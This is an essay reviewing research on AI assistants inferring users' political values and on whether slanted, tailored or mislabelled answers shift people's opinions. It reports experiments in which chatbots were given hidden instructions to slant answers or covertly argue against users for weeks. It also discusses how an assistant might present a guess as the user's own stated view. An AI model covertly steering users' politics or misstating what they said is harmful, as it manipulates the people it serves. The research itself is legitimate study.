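The researchers also had trouble getting some opinions into memory. ChatGPT argued against the Republican persona's opposition to diversity programmes, and after 20 messages it still had not stored that view. It did so only when the researchers directly told it to remember. A profile can therefore lack a view that the user has stated many times, leaving the system to infer what it could have stored.

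### When a guess survives a correction

Ellen could tell her assistant more about herself, but this may not fully replace what it has inferred. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, tested this with demographic groups instead of political values. They built 14,000 conversations in which a simulated user asked three small open models for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or personality traits. Some users began by stating their age, gender, race or social class. Some conversations covered topics stereotypically linked to a particular group.

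The researchers used a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained to read the user's group from the model's internal activity. When users stated nothing about themselves but talked about stereotypically Asian interests, the probe classified 98.8% of them as Asian in Gemma 2 9B, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics.

The more worrying cases are those where the topics clashed with the identity users had stated. In Gemma, the probe picked the stereotyped group more often than the stated one for users who had said they were white or non-binary. Across the cases where this happened, the probe picked the stereotyped group in 56–74% of conversations and the stated group in 24–39%. Llama 3.1 8B retained stated identities better, but the probe still picked the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations.

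Asking a model what it assumes would not have revealed this. The models rarely named the stereotyped group when a user asked directly, "What is my gender?" But Gemma named the stereotyped gender more often, by 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points, when users asked for advice or a piece of writing in which their gender mattered.

Neplenbroek and colleagues then used the probe to correct the models. The probe's weights for each group define a direction in the model's internal activity. Adding a multiple of these weights to that activity while the model writes shifts its representation of the user toward that group. When the researchers shifted it toward the identity the user had stated, the models represented that identity as the most likely one in more than 77% of conversations, and in every conversation for many groups. When the shift was too strong, the answers contained only the group's name.

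The method failed when the user had stated nothing. The researchers pushed the models toward "no information", but the models then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often when answering indirect questions. Imputed values raise the same problem, because the user has made no statement to push the model toward. It may be easier to make a model respect what Ellen has said than to stop it from guessing the rest.

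### Cues that made little difference

Models adjust their answers to some user traits more than others. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) gave models short biographies that varied the user's ideology, race, gender, age and education, then asked them questions from national election surveys. In the open models, answers for liberal and conservative users differed by 0.83 to 1.48 points on a five-point scale. Race, gender, age and education had small and inconsistent effects. On a measure of how well each trait explained the answers, ideology scored between 0.12 and 0.37 in the open models, and no other trait scored above 0.02.

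These results are evidence against the idea that an assistant will assign someone a set of political opinions because she is 70 or has a degree. The same experiment does support the idea that an assistant will infer someone's view on a particular issue from her general ideology. But age adds little to a guess about someone's politics once a biography describes her as conservative, so a model might rely on age more if it had no other information.

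Two newer commercial models responded less to ideology, with gaps of 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna. Claude Haiku 5.5 also declined to answer 17.9% of the questions with biographies at the first attempt. The commercial models differed more when Macmillan-Scott and colleagues reworded questions and told the models nothing about the user. On multiple-choice questions, replacing a term such as "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants" reversed the side GPT-6 Luna took in 20.9% of pairs. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 5.5 hardly ever switched sides, with rates no higher than 0.9%. People reveal their politics through such words without meaning to, but a model may be reacting to what the words imply about the issue rather than inferring the user's politics.

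A record of past conversations doesn't automatically lead to tailoring either. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), two models did not mirror users' political views significantly more when they had such a record. Mirroring rose only when the model understood the user's politics very accurately from the record, and then by a quarter to half a point on the rating scale compared with records from which it drew no conclusion. Demographics again made no significant difference. This suggests that a model has to form a belief about the user's politics before it tailors its answers to them. But a measure of mirroring can't detect Ellen's problem, because an answer fitted to a wrong guess about her doesn't mirror her views.

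A model can also infer something about a user without acting on it. In an informal test of several frontier models, one simulated user mentioned Aspen and boarding school, while another mentioned double shifts and trouble heating an apartment. Gemini 3.1 Pro later guessed that the first earned about ten times as much as the second, but its salary advice to the two differed by only about 2%. Small hints about the user changed book and travel recommendations more readily. Perhaps developers have trained models to ignore such guesses where using them would look like discrimination. That training might or might not cover political questions, and the Princeton audits suggest that ChatGPT doesn't entirely ignore what it guesses or knows about users.

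### A pull toward the centre

The best-known contrary result comes from the Financial Times. In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (March 2026), John Burn-Murdoch reported that the most widely used chatbots steer people away from extreme positions. Grok pulled conversations toward the centre-right, and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pulled them toward the centre-left. Hardliners on both sides moved toward moderate views on average, even when the chatbot knew their politics.

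Burn-Murdoch used simulated users, not real people. According to James Rosen-Birch's critique for UnHerd (2026), Burn-Murdoch used survey data to tell half of them what to believe, then had the simulated users discuss politics with the chatbots. The survey was the Cooperative Election Study, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026). Burn-Murdoch then calculated each user's new position as 80% of the old one plus 20% of the chatbot's.

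With this formula, a user becomes more moderate whenever the chatbot's answer is less extreme than the user's opinion, and for hardliners almost any answer is. The analysis is therefore evidence of where the chatbots' answers lie, but it assumes their effect on people. Rosen-Birch objects that the study cited for the 20% figure tested chatbots instructed to persuade, which leaves open whether ordinary slanted answers change minds.

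Even if the pull is real, chatbots could still be tailoring their answers. Suppose a chatbot's answers are at +1 for Republicans and −1 for Democrats, on a scale from −3 to +3. By Burn-Murdoch's formula, a hardline Republican at +3 moves to +2.6, and a hardline Democrat at −3 moves to −2.6. Both become more moderate, although the chatbot has told them different things. A Republican who starts at 0 moves to +0.2, away from the centre and toward the rest of the party. An average over hardliners would not include that person.

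## Do slanted or tailored answers change what people think?

An answer slanted toward a group's norm agrees with most members and contradicts the rest. If assistants gave every Republican an answer that favoured the death penalty, about 84% of them would read a defence of a view they already hold and have little reason to change, while Ellen would read a case against hers. Any pull toward the norm therefore mainly affects atypical members, and we can learn most about them from experiments in which an AI argued against people's existing views.

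In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether 12 faces looked more sad or more happy overall, saw an AI's answer, and could then change their own. They changed it on 32.7% of the trials where the AI disagreed and 0.3% of those where it agreed. People give up a snap judgement about faces far more easily than a moral conviction, so they would change their answers much less often if an AI disagreed with them about the death penalty.

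Lopsided effects are easy to miss in an average. Suppose slanted answers win support for the death penalty from one in twenty of the Republicans who, like Ellen, oppose it. Opponents make up 15% of the party, so support among all Republicans rises by only 0.75 percentage points. A study that reported only this party-wide change would make the answers look harmless.

Typical members of a group might change their views too. Most models in *Alignment by Stereotyping* exaggerated the distance between groups, and an assistant that did the same might give typical Republicans an answer more extreme than their own view. Many participants in these experiments were given the other party's arguments, but Ellen's assistant would give her arguments from her own party. She might trust those more, or she might have heard them for years and already rejected them.

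### Chatbots with hidden instructions

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats each talk to one of three versions of GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions made one version liberal and another conservative, while the third stayed neutral. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, but not that it might be biased. They gave their opinions on two obscure topics, asked the chatbot about each, and gave their opinions again. Most used it like a search engine, and about 81% of first messages asked what the topic was.

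The table compares the biased versions with the neutral one. Positive numbers are shifts in the conservative direction, and asterisks mark statistically significant results.

| Topic usually supported by | Participants | Liberal chatbot | Conservative chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | Democrats | −0.85* | +0.98* |
| Conservatives | Republicans | −0.79* | +0.19 |
| Liberals | Democrats | +0.01 | +1.44* |
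| Liberals | Republicans | +0.20 | +1.42* |

These are coefficients from a logistic model, so +0.98 means that the conservative chatbot multiplied the odds of a more conservative shift by about 2.7. On the conservative topics, it moved Democrats but had no detectable effect on Republicans. Fisher and colleagues think the Republicans already agreed with it and had little room to move, as we would expect of typical members of a group.

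But Democrats also moved when the liberal chatbot discussed conservative topics, where most of them presumably already leaned toward its view. Agreement may push people further when they have thought little about a subject. One topic was covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage, and few participants are likely to have had firm views on it. The liberal chatbot showed no effect on liberal topics because the neutral chatbot had already moved both parties in the liberal direction, leaving little for the liberal one to add.

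In a second task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four city services, and the chatbot commented on their plan. Democrats with the conservative chatbot took 5.7 percentage points from education and added 5.5 to veterans' services. Republicans with the liberal chatbot took 6.6 points from public safety and added 5.0 to education. Participants who noticed the bias were influenced about as much as those who didn't, while those who said they knew more about AI were influenced slightly less.

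This is good evidence that slanted answers can move people's opinions away from their own side. But the slant was much cruder than the one Princeton CITP measured in real ChatGPT accounts, and Fisher and colleagues measured opinions right after the conversation.

### Suggestions that finish the user's sentences

An assistant can also influence people while it helps them write. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side. The assistant affected the opinions they expressed in their posts and in a survey afterwards.

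*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues, 2026) extended this to political topics in two experiments with 2,582 people. One topic was whether the death penalty should be illegal, which was also Ellen's topic. Others included standardised testing and voting by felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants moved about half a point toward the assistant's side on a five-point scale, even when they did not accept its suggestions, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*.

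Half a point is a large shift for such a familiar topic. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions changed views more than ready-made arguments did and affected people of all political leanings. Warning participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift. The researchers' explanation is that people partly persuade themselves by writing the slanted view. If people who rejected the suggestions also shifted, writing can't be the whole explanation, though they had still read the suggestions while working out what to say.

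If this carries over to ordinary use, the assistant may influence Ellen more when she asks for help with her letter to the newspaper than when she asks a question. A profile that lists her as a supporter of the death penalty would affect every suggested sentence. The experiments gave the assistant a fixed position instead of having it infer the writer's, so they tested its influence on writers but not its inferences about them.

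*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) studied two sources of slant in AI-written summaries of history, using Wikipedia as the comparison. One is the model's default slant, and the other is the way someone prompts it. A value profile works like a prompt, except that the user doesn't write it and may never see it.

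### When nobody tells the model to persuade

Most assistants are not instructed to argue for a side, so their influence may be much weaker. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models told to argue a position with models that held an informational conversation. It reports a large effect when models were told to argue and none when the conversation was informational. The estimate for informational conversations was precise enough to rule out even the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

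This seems to contradict Fisher and colleagues, whose participants also asked ordinary informational questions. The results probably differ because Fisher's chatbots were more strongly slanted. They had hidden instructions to take a side on each topic, so even a question about what covenant marriage is could get a partisan answer. Participants were influenced even though the intention was hidden. In the other experiment, the models' own leanings may have been too weak to change people's views.

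An assistant can also change which values people weigh without favouring any conclusion. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, gave 200 American adults three dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city or stay with a partner who prefers the current one. For each dilemma, participants wrote advice and then answered a third of the 57-item values questionnaire. Before writing advice on the second dilemma, three-quarters talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help people think and never to recommend anything. The rest read a fixed AI-written text about it.

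After the conversations, participants gave more weight to values that concern their own interests than did those who had read the text. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations) and came mostly from higher ratings of personal advancement. All three models moved people in nearly the same direction. By the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference from the control group had almost vanished.

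The conversations also took about 3.7 minutes longer than reading the text, and Rahman and colleagues point out that they can't separate the effect of the exchange from that of the extra time. How much participants liked the AI did not detectably predict how much their views changed.

The experiment did not involve tailoring. A given model's replies about a dilemma were very similar whoever was asking, with an average similarity of 0.88 to 0.90 on a scale where 1 means identical. The participants' own messages scored 0.49 to 0.56. So the shift moved everyone in one direction, and it didn't make people's rankings of values detectably more alike. The experiment does show that a conversation can affect a decision while someone is making it. If Ellen fills in her ballot right after talking to the assistant, the conversation could affect her vote even if the shift fades within an hour.

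### Eight weeks of hidden argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) provides the best evidence against a large effect in daily life. The researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first group spent eight weeks using a chatbot that secretly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used the same chatbot without the secret arguments. The third did the same as the second, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

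The hidden arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, which corresponds to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

Everyone in the first group was in Ellen's position, since the chatbot argued against what they thought. The group had no typical members who already agreed with the chatbot and would lower the average effect, so the problem with party-wide averages doesn't explain the small result. The chatbot's arguments were also meant to change people's minds, whereas the answers of an assistant with a mistaken profile are not.

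It is harder to tell why the open conversation worked so much better. The two groups differed in whether the chatbot was open about its purpose, how much argument they met at once, and how recently they had met it. A single conversation devoted to the policy may contain more argument about it than two months of requests for recipes and emails. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. That is reassuring about users who rarely discuss politics with an assistant, but less so about users like Ellen, who has asked hers how to think about the death penalty and will get an answer devoted to that question.

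Openly persuasive AI is very effective. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems persuaded people more than championship debaters and professional canvassers did, even when the experts had chosen their issues and researched them in advance. In the last experiment, AI was nearly three times as effective as canvassers from a fundraising firm at raising real donations to Save the Children.

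Most of the advantage seems to come from the amount of information the systems supply. After coaching, human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports similar evidence from election experiments, in which chatbots told not to use facts were far less persuasive. Ellen's imagined answer, which is accurate but one-sided, also supplies information, though much less than a full debate does.

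### Does fitting the argument to the person help?

Two large bodies of evidence suggest that fitting an argument to the reader makes it only slightly more persuasive than a general one. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 people each talk to one of 19 models that tried to persuade them of a political position. Adapting the argument to a person's demographics or initial opinion added little persuasive effect compared with changing the model's training or persuasive strategy.

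Argyle and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of AI persuasion, including messages customised to the individual and interactive exchanges. All four changed attitudes, but neither customisation nor interaction did much better than a single generic message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* also found that customisation added little, but it found a larger benefit from interaction. Talking to a model changed opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a message from it, or roughly 10 points on a 100-point scale instead of 7.

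In a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues, however, people found messages more persuasive when ChatGPT had tailored them to the reader's personality traits or political ideology. The tailoring also affected how much people were willing to pay or donate. Perhaps tailoring helps more with a short advertisement than with an argument about policy, where persuasion depends mostly on the facts.

These findings don't settle Ellen's case. The researchers fixed the conclusion in advance and let the AI adapt how it argued, but when an assistant answers from imputed values, the user's profile determines which conclusion the answer favours. Without a profile, the assistant might have given Ellen a balanced answer or one that leaned against executions. Its guess about her turned the answer toward support. Tailoring could therefore determine which way people move even if it made arguments no more persuasive.

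A wrong profile may even make the argument weaker. Ellen objects to taking any life, and arguments about deterrence and retribution, chosen to suit someone else, don't address that objection. An assistant would be more likely to change her mind if it found out what she believes.

### Five days of personalised advice

People also have to be willing to take an assistant's advice. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-day Google DeepMind trial, completed by 992 people, that tested whether personalisation affects that willingness. Each day, participants spent 15 to 20 minutes talking to a chatbot about a topic such as setting boundaries or planning a difficult conversation. One group's chatbot had no memory, a second group's had summaries of the person's earlier sessions, and the third group's had a profile from a long intake survey whose topics included personality,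 politics and moral values.

After the first session, both personalised groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than the control group was. The gap was 0.35 standard deviations for the memory group and 0.41 for the survey-profile group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find a chatbot presumptuous if it seems to know them before they have got used to it.

The memory group's results cast doubt on this explanation. On the first day there were no earlier sessions to draw on, so its chatbot had no more information about users than the control group's did. It had only the instructions on how to personalise, and the researchers acknowledge that these may account for the difference. If so, the instructions might also explain the survey group's reluctance.

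Willingness to take advice rose over the five days in every group, and fastest in the survey group. The researchers' estimates imply that the survey group's gap shrank from 0.39 points on the rating scale after the first session to about 0.19 after the fifth. New users may therefore resist advice based on a mistaken profile more than people who have had the assistant for months.

Participants noticed the personalisation, even though the chatbots were instructed to be subtle. Both personalised groups rated the responses as much more personalised than the control group did (by 0.67 and 0.79 standard deviations), and they didn't find the chatbot significantly creepier. But users can more easily notice that an assistant has remembered their hobbies than that it has left out an argument they would have found convincing.

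The trial offers evidence about whether people accept personalised advice, which matters because advice they reject is unlikely to influence them. It did not measure change in values, so it can't show whether the advice made anyone more typical of their group. The chatbots also worked from what participants had stated rather than from inferred values, and Akbulut and colleagues name the effect of inferred attributes as an important gap.

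### Less confident, but not more convinced

The preprint *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* gives some support to the idea that atypical members are affected most. Participants had personalised conversations in which an AI tried to strengthen their stated views, tried to weaken them, or talked about something other than politics. The issues included housing, immigration and economic policy. Attempts to weaken people's views made them less confident for up to 21 days, while attempts to strengthen their views had no detectable effect.

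The researchers knew what each participant thought, so the AI could aim its arguments correctly. An assistant that wrongly assumes Ellen holds the typical Republican view may try to support her opinion but end up arguing against it, with the same words that would leave a typical Republican unmoved.

Agreement may have shown no effect partly because of a limit in measurement. Someone who is already very sure about immigration can't report being much surer. Democrats in Fisher and colleagues' study became more opposed to conservative topics after hearing from a liberal chatbot, but those topics were obscure enough that their views had plenty of room to shift. I expect agreement to matter less on issues that people know well, as the preprint found.

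People can also lose confidence in a view without changing sides. Ellen might still oppose executions but feel less certain, and leave that question blank on the ballot. A survey that measured only which side she was on would show no change, and an assistant that treated her silence as agreement might wrongly record that she had switched sides.

### From experiments to everyday advice

People seem to move more easily on some political questions than on others. Vanguard reports that in the election experiments, chatbots arguing for Kamala Harris in 2024 moved Trump supporters almost four points toward her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, supporters of the opposing side moved by up to 10 points. About one in 25 Americans changed their stated voting intention, compared with roughly one in 10 people in the other two countries. Perhaps Americans had already heard so much about both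 candidates that a chatbot could tell them little that was new.

Everyday questions are often about less familiar issues. A user may have firm views about crime but none about the wording of a sentencing bill, a change to zoning rules or a school's discipline policy. On such questions, a slanted answer has fewer existing opinions to overcome, and Fisher and colleagues' results suggest that it could move both typical and atypical members of a group. Opinions on the death penalty are harder for an assistant to shift, but the half-point shift in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiments shows that they aren't fixed.

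The other big uncertainty is how long the effects last, since most of these experiments measured opinions within minutes. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. Vanguard reports that about half of the effect remained in Britain and a third in the United States.

Fading limits how far repeated nudges can add up. Suppose that 40% of a shift remains after a month and that it fades at a steady rate, so about 81% remains after a week. If an assistant gave Ellen one equal nudge every week, the total after eight weeks would be about 4.3 times a single nudge, and it would never exceed about 5.2 times, however long she continued. On this model, weekly nudges of 0.008 standard deviations would add up over eight weeks to the 0.034 that Velez and colleagues found.

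The assumption that each shift fades steadily may be wrong. If part of each shift is permanent, the total keeps growing for as long as the nudges continue, and eight weeks is too short to show whether this happens. Over ten years of use, an assistant might have a larger effect than any of these experiments could detect, or its influence might level off within a few months.

Advice can also change what people do without changing what they think. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans in July 2026 and let some talk to an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes. Most asked about their household budgets, and the assistant generally told them to cut back. The conversations changed how people's expectations about inflation affected their planned and actual spending, but their uncertainty, their explanations of inflation and their understanding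 of economics stayed largely the same.

Voting on the death penalty differs from these practical questions, on which many people want to be told what to do. But Ellen could plausibly follow her assistant's suggestion on a ballot measure she found confusing without changing her opinion of executions. She would still say she opposes them, but a profile updated only with her vote would list her as a supporter.

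## Do people grow more typical when they are treated as typical?

An assistant might also change Ellen's view of executions without arguing for them. Suppose she asks about her ballot and the answer begins, "Given your values, you will probably care most about justice for the victims." She learns what kind of person the assistant takes her to be, and she may start to see herself that way. She could get the same message less openly from an answer that simply opened with the victims' families. This is an *implied label*, a message about what kind of person you are that comes from how someone treats you rather than from anything they say about you.

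*Making Up People*, an essay by the philosopher Ian Hacking in the London Review of Books, describes how scientists change people by classifying them, so that the old classification no longer quite fits. Hacking called this the *looping effect*. His main example is multiple personality, which a few psychiatrists began to diagnose around 1970. Early patients had two or three personalities. Within a decade the average was 17, and doctors had come to expect so many as a standard symptom. Hacking was interested in how, by 1985, the disorder had become a way for people to experience themselves and live among others, which it had not been in 1955. He thought it pointless to argue over whether it was real.

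Hacking lists ten "engines" that drive this process. They include counting people, setting norms and finding correlations, all of which can go into a value profile. But the patients in his example knew their diagnosis, and talk shows had told much of the public what it involved, whereas Ellen may never see her profile. We also can't tell from his example how much the label alone changed patients, because therapists were encouraging them to find more personalities. Hacking acknowledges a rival view that treatments, not ideas, change people. Separating the effect of the label from the effect of the treatment takes an experiment.

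### Adverts as labels

*An Audience of One* (Summers, Smith and Reczek, 2016) tested whether a targeted advert can act as a label. In one of its four studies, 188 students browsed the internet for ten minutes and then saw an advert for an invented restaurant that served "sophisticated" American classics. According to Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016), the researchers told some students that they were seeing the advert because of their browsing, told others it was because of their age and gender, and gave the rest no reason. Students in the browsing group were more likely than the others to think the advert implied that they had sophisticated tastes, and more likely to want a discount coupon for the restaurant. All the students saw the same advert, so the difference came from why they believed they were seeing it.

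In another study, people who thought their own behaviour had prompted an advert for a "green" product saw themselves as greener and were more inclined to give money to an environmental charity. The researchers' article in The Conversation, *Online ads know who you are but can they change you too*, connects this to older work on labelling. In a classic experiment, people who had donated to charity were more likely to donate again if someone had called them charitable.

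The effect occurred only if people believed that the advert reflected their own behaviour. Students who thought it was based on age and gender were no keener on the coupon than those who had heard no reason. The label also had to be plausible. Adverts for outdoor products did not change how people with no interest in the outdoors saw themselves.

A profile built from a user's own answers may meet both conditions. Ellen remembers answering five questions, so she has good reason to think the assistant's picture of her reflects what she said. Most of that picture is right, which makes the rest easier to believe. If she had given only her age and state, and the assistant had then treated her as a conservative, she could have dismissed this as a guess about people like her.

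The effect, though, depends on where the user thinks the label came from. An assistant could infer Ellen's support for the death penalty from her party alone and still introduce it with "based on what you've told me". She would then mistake a group average for a conclusion about her personally.

Shrinkage could make such labels more believable. In the earlier example, the user was two standard deviations from her group's norm, and after five answers the system estimated that she was 1.11 away. That estimate is too low but on the correct side of the average, so she might accept it as a fair description, while she would more easily reject a profile that described her as completely typical. Summers and colleagues found that targeting had to be at least moderately accurate to work, and shrinkage tends to produce moderately accurate estimates.

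A label has to be plausible to work, so members who are sure it is wrong will probably ignore it. Typical members already fit it, so it is most likely to move people whose views are mixed or half-formed. As with slanted answers, Ellen would probably be easier to move on a sentencing bill than on executions. Even on the bill, the effect may be weaker than in the experiments, because taking a new position on punishment is a much bigger change than feeling sophisticated about food.

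People can find demographic labels insulting as well as unconvincing. The UCLA Anderson Review describes a Facebook campaign in which Shaddy, Friedman and Toubia showed adverts for a hard seltzer to more than 135,000 women. Half saw a version that gave their gender as the reason for the advert. The review presents the result as evidence that annoying people with broad stereotypes hurts advertisers.

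### Answers that people never gave

An advert only hints at what someone is like, but researchers at Lund University in Sweden showed people false records of their own political opinions. They were studying *choice blindness*, which is the failure to notice when someone attributes to you a choice you didn't make.

*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments with 140 and 232 people, most in their early twenties. Participants used a tablet to mark how far they agreed with 12 statements about health care, education and the environment. An experimenter then went over four of the answers with them. The software had secretly moved two of these to the opposite side of the scale, so that someone who favoured free homework help for all pupils, for example, appeared to oppose it. Half of the participants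 only read out and confirmed each answer, while the other half also explained why they held that view. Anyone could change an answer that looked wrong.

Participants corrected 48% of the reversed answers in the first experiment and 50% in the second. They rated the same statements again on paper a few minutes later and about a week later. The table shows how often the new rating was on the opposite side of the scale from the original.

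| Answer | Experiment 1, minutes later | Experiment 1, a week later | Experiment 2, minutes later | Experiment 2, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed and accepted | 73% | 41% | 67% | 47% |
| Reversed and corrected | 10% | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| Not reversed | 11% | 12% | 13% | 17% |

The top row exaggerates the effect somewhat. Participants were more likely to correct views they held confidently, so the answers they accepted might have drifted anyway. Comparing all the reversed answers with those left alone is fairer, because the software chose at random which to reverse. In that comparison, reversing an answer moved later ratings by 12 to 13 mm on a 100 mm scale after a few minutes, and by about 5 to 7 mm after a week. Corrected answers hardly moved, so nearly all of the change came from the half that people accepted. Those must have shifted by roughly 9 to 15 mm each after a week,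 which is still a large change given that each followed a single false answer that nobody mentioned again in that time.

People may persuade themselves by giving reasons for a false answer, which would fit the co-writing experiments described earlier, but the evidence here is weak. Strandberg and colleagues estimate from both experiments together that, after a week, accepted answers were still about 10 mm from their original position if people had only confirmed them, and about 20 mm if they had explained them. But people who had to explain their answers also corrected more of the reversals (53% against 44% in the first experiment, and 56% against 46% in the second), so the false answers they did accept may have concerned views they cared less about. Across all reversed answers, the difference between explaining and confirming was only about 3 mm and was not statistically significant in either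 experiment. People who talked for longer about an accepted answer also did not shift further.

The researchers think that people infer their own opinions partly from what they seem to have said, much as they would infer someone else's. A participant who accepted a reversed answer had two pieces of evidence about her view, her memory of it and the mark on the screen. If she gave them equal weight, she would end up about halfway between them, which is roughly where the ratings were a few minutes later. On this account, she is reasoning sensibly from a record that happens to be false.

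People who described themselves as politically involved corrected no more reversals than others did. Those who scored higher on a short test of careful reasoning corrected more, as did people further to the left. The researchers think the left-right difference arose because more participants were strongly left-wing than strongly right-wing.

All of this concerns opinions on particular policies. Strandberg and colleagues say it is still unknown whether people could become more altruistic, fair or patriotic by accepting false feedback about their values. In an earlier experiment that included moral principles, 69% of participants missed at least one of two reversals of their answers, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had written (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012, *Lifting the Veil of Morality*). It tested whether people notice a false answer about morality, not whether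 the answer changes them.

### From false answers to votes

The same laboratory tested voting intentions during the 2010 Swedish election campaign. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, asked voters in Malmö and Lund which of two coalitions they supported, then had them fill in a 12-item "election compass" on issues that divided the coalitions. For 113 of the voters, the experimenter filled in a second form favouring the other side while they wrote, then stuck it over the original by sleight of hand. This changed an average of 6.8 of the 12 answers.

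Participants corrected only 22% of the altered answers they had to explain. The experimenter then added up the answers with them, and 92% accepted a total that put them in the opposing camp. Their voting intention moved an average of 15.9 mm toward that camp on a 100 mm scale, compared with 1.7 mm toward the true total among 47 people with unaltered answers. One in ten switched from firm support for one coalition to firm support for the other, and another 19% went from supporting one to being undecided. The paper's best-known figure, that 48% were open to changing sides, is less impressive because it includes 12% who were undecided both before and after.

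The researchers revealed the trick immediately afterwards, so nobody knows whether any votes changed. The result did not hold in Argentina, where Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, tried the method and found no change in voting intentions. Their participants were also less confident about the altered answers, even when they had not noticed the alteration, so they may have kept some of their original view. In the United States, *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to the other party's candidate, at least briefly.

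About half of the Swedes who did not move gave their ideological identity or their past votes as the reason for ignoring the total. That identity protected them because the false answers put them on the other side. But a wrong guess about Ellen would put her more firmly on her own side. If her assistant implies that she supports the death penalty, as other conservatives do, her loyalty to conservatism might make the label more attractive. None of these experiments tested a false answer that made someone look more typical of their own party.

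### How close is this to "given your values"?

If an assistant told Ellen "you said you support the death penalty" when it had only inferred this, it would in effect repeat the Lund experiments. She would have a false record of her own opinion and might well trust it. This could happen if a system stored its guesses in the same list as the user's statements and later failed to distinguish them.

"Given your values" is weaker because it presents an inference rather than a record. The participants in Lund thought they were looking at marks they had made a few minutes earlier, whereas Ellen knows that she never discussed executions with her assistant and can think, "I didn't say that." If an inference is wrong, an obvious possible explanation is that the software made a mistake. People in the election experiment blamed themselves, saying that they had misread the question or marked the wrong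 end of the scale.

In other ways an assistant has more opportunity to influence people. Strandberg and colleagues reversed opinions that people had already formed, and people's memories of their original opinions made the false answers harder to accept. A user who has never considered a question has no original opinion to remember. The experimenters also stayed out of the discussion, while an assistant can supply reasons for the view it attributes to the user and help her write them down. It can also repeat the label for months, although nobody has tested whether repetition would strengthen the label's effect or give the user more chances to notice the error.

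An assistant's label would be roughly correct for most people, whereas every reversal in the Lund experiments was false, so a typical user's experience would be quite unlike the experiments. An atypical user may also be more trusting, because the system will have been right about her many times before it is wrong.

### Voting advice applications

Millions of people already use voting advice applications, which are websites or apps that ask users whether they agree with a series of policy statements, often a few dozen, and then show how closely their answers match each party's positions. Voters used the Dutch version, Stemwijzer, 6.8 million times before the 2017 election, though some people used it more than once. The country had 12.9 million eligible voters.

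This is probably the long-running practice most similar to an assistant that works from a value profile. The label is explicit, comes from the user's own answers, and is usually plausible, so it should meet both conditions that Summers and colleagues identified.

*Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Voting Advice Applications* (Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz, 2021) combined 55 estimates from 22 studies with 73,673 participants. People who used an application had 1.44 times the odds of changing their vote or voting intention compared with people who didn't. For example, if 20% of non-users changed their vote, about 26% of users did. But most of these studies compared people who chose to use an application with people who did not, and someone who looks for voting advice may already be thinking of switching. The effects were much smaller in studies that assigned people at random.

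*Quality Not Quantity* (Frese, Hix and Lachat, 2025) reports the largest such experiments so far, with 6,501 people in Germany, Italy and France before the 2024 European Parliament election. The researchers encouraged a random half to use an application called EuroMPmatch, and about 40% of that half did. The encouragement had no detectable effect on whether people voted, how much they knew about the parties or how many switched parties. About 18% switched in both groups. The researchers also found no detectable effect when they estimated it only for people who used the application because they were encouraged to.

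The advice did affect which party people chose. Suppose a user agrees with one party on 71% of the issues and with another on 70%. Only the first appears at the top of her list, though the two match her views almost equally well. Frese and colleagues compared parties that narrowly came first with parties that narrowly missed, and found that coming first raised a party's chance of getting the user's vote by 2 to 6 percentage points. They found no such jump at arbitrary thresholds in the group that had not received the encouragement. The effect was larger when the top two parties differed ideologically.

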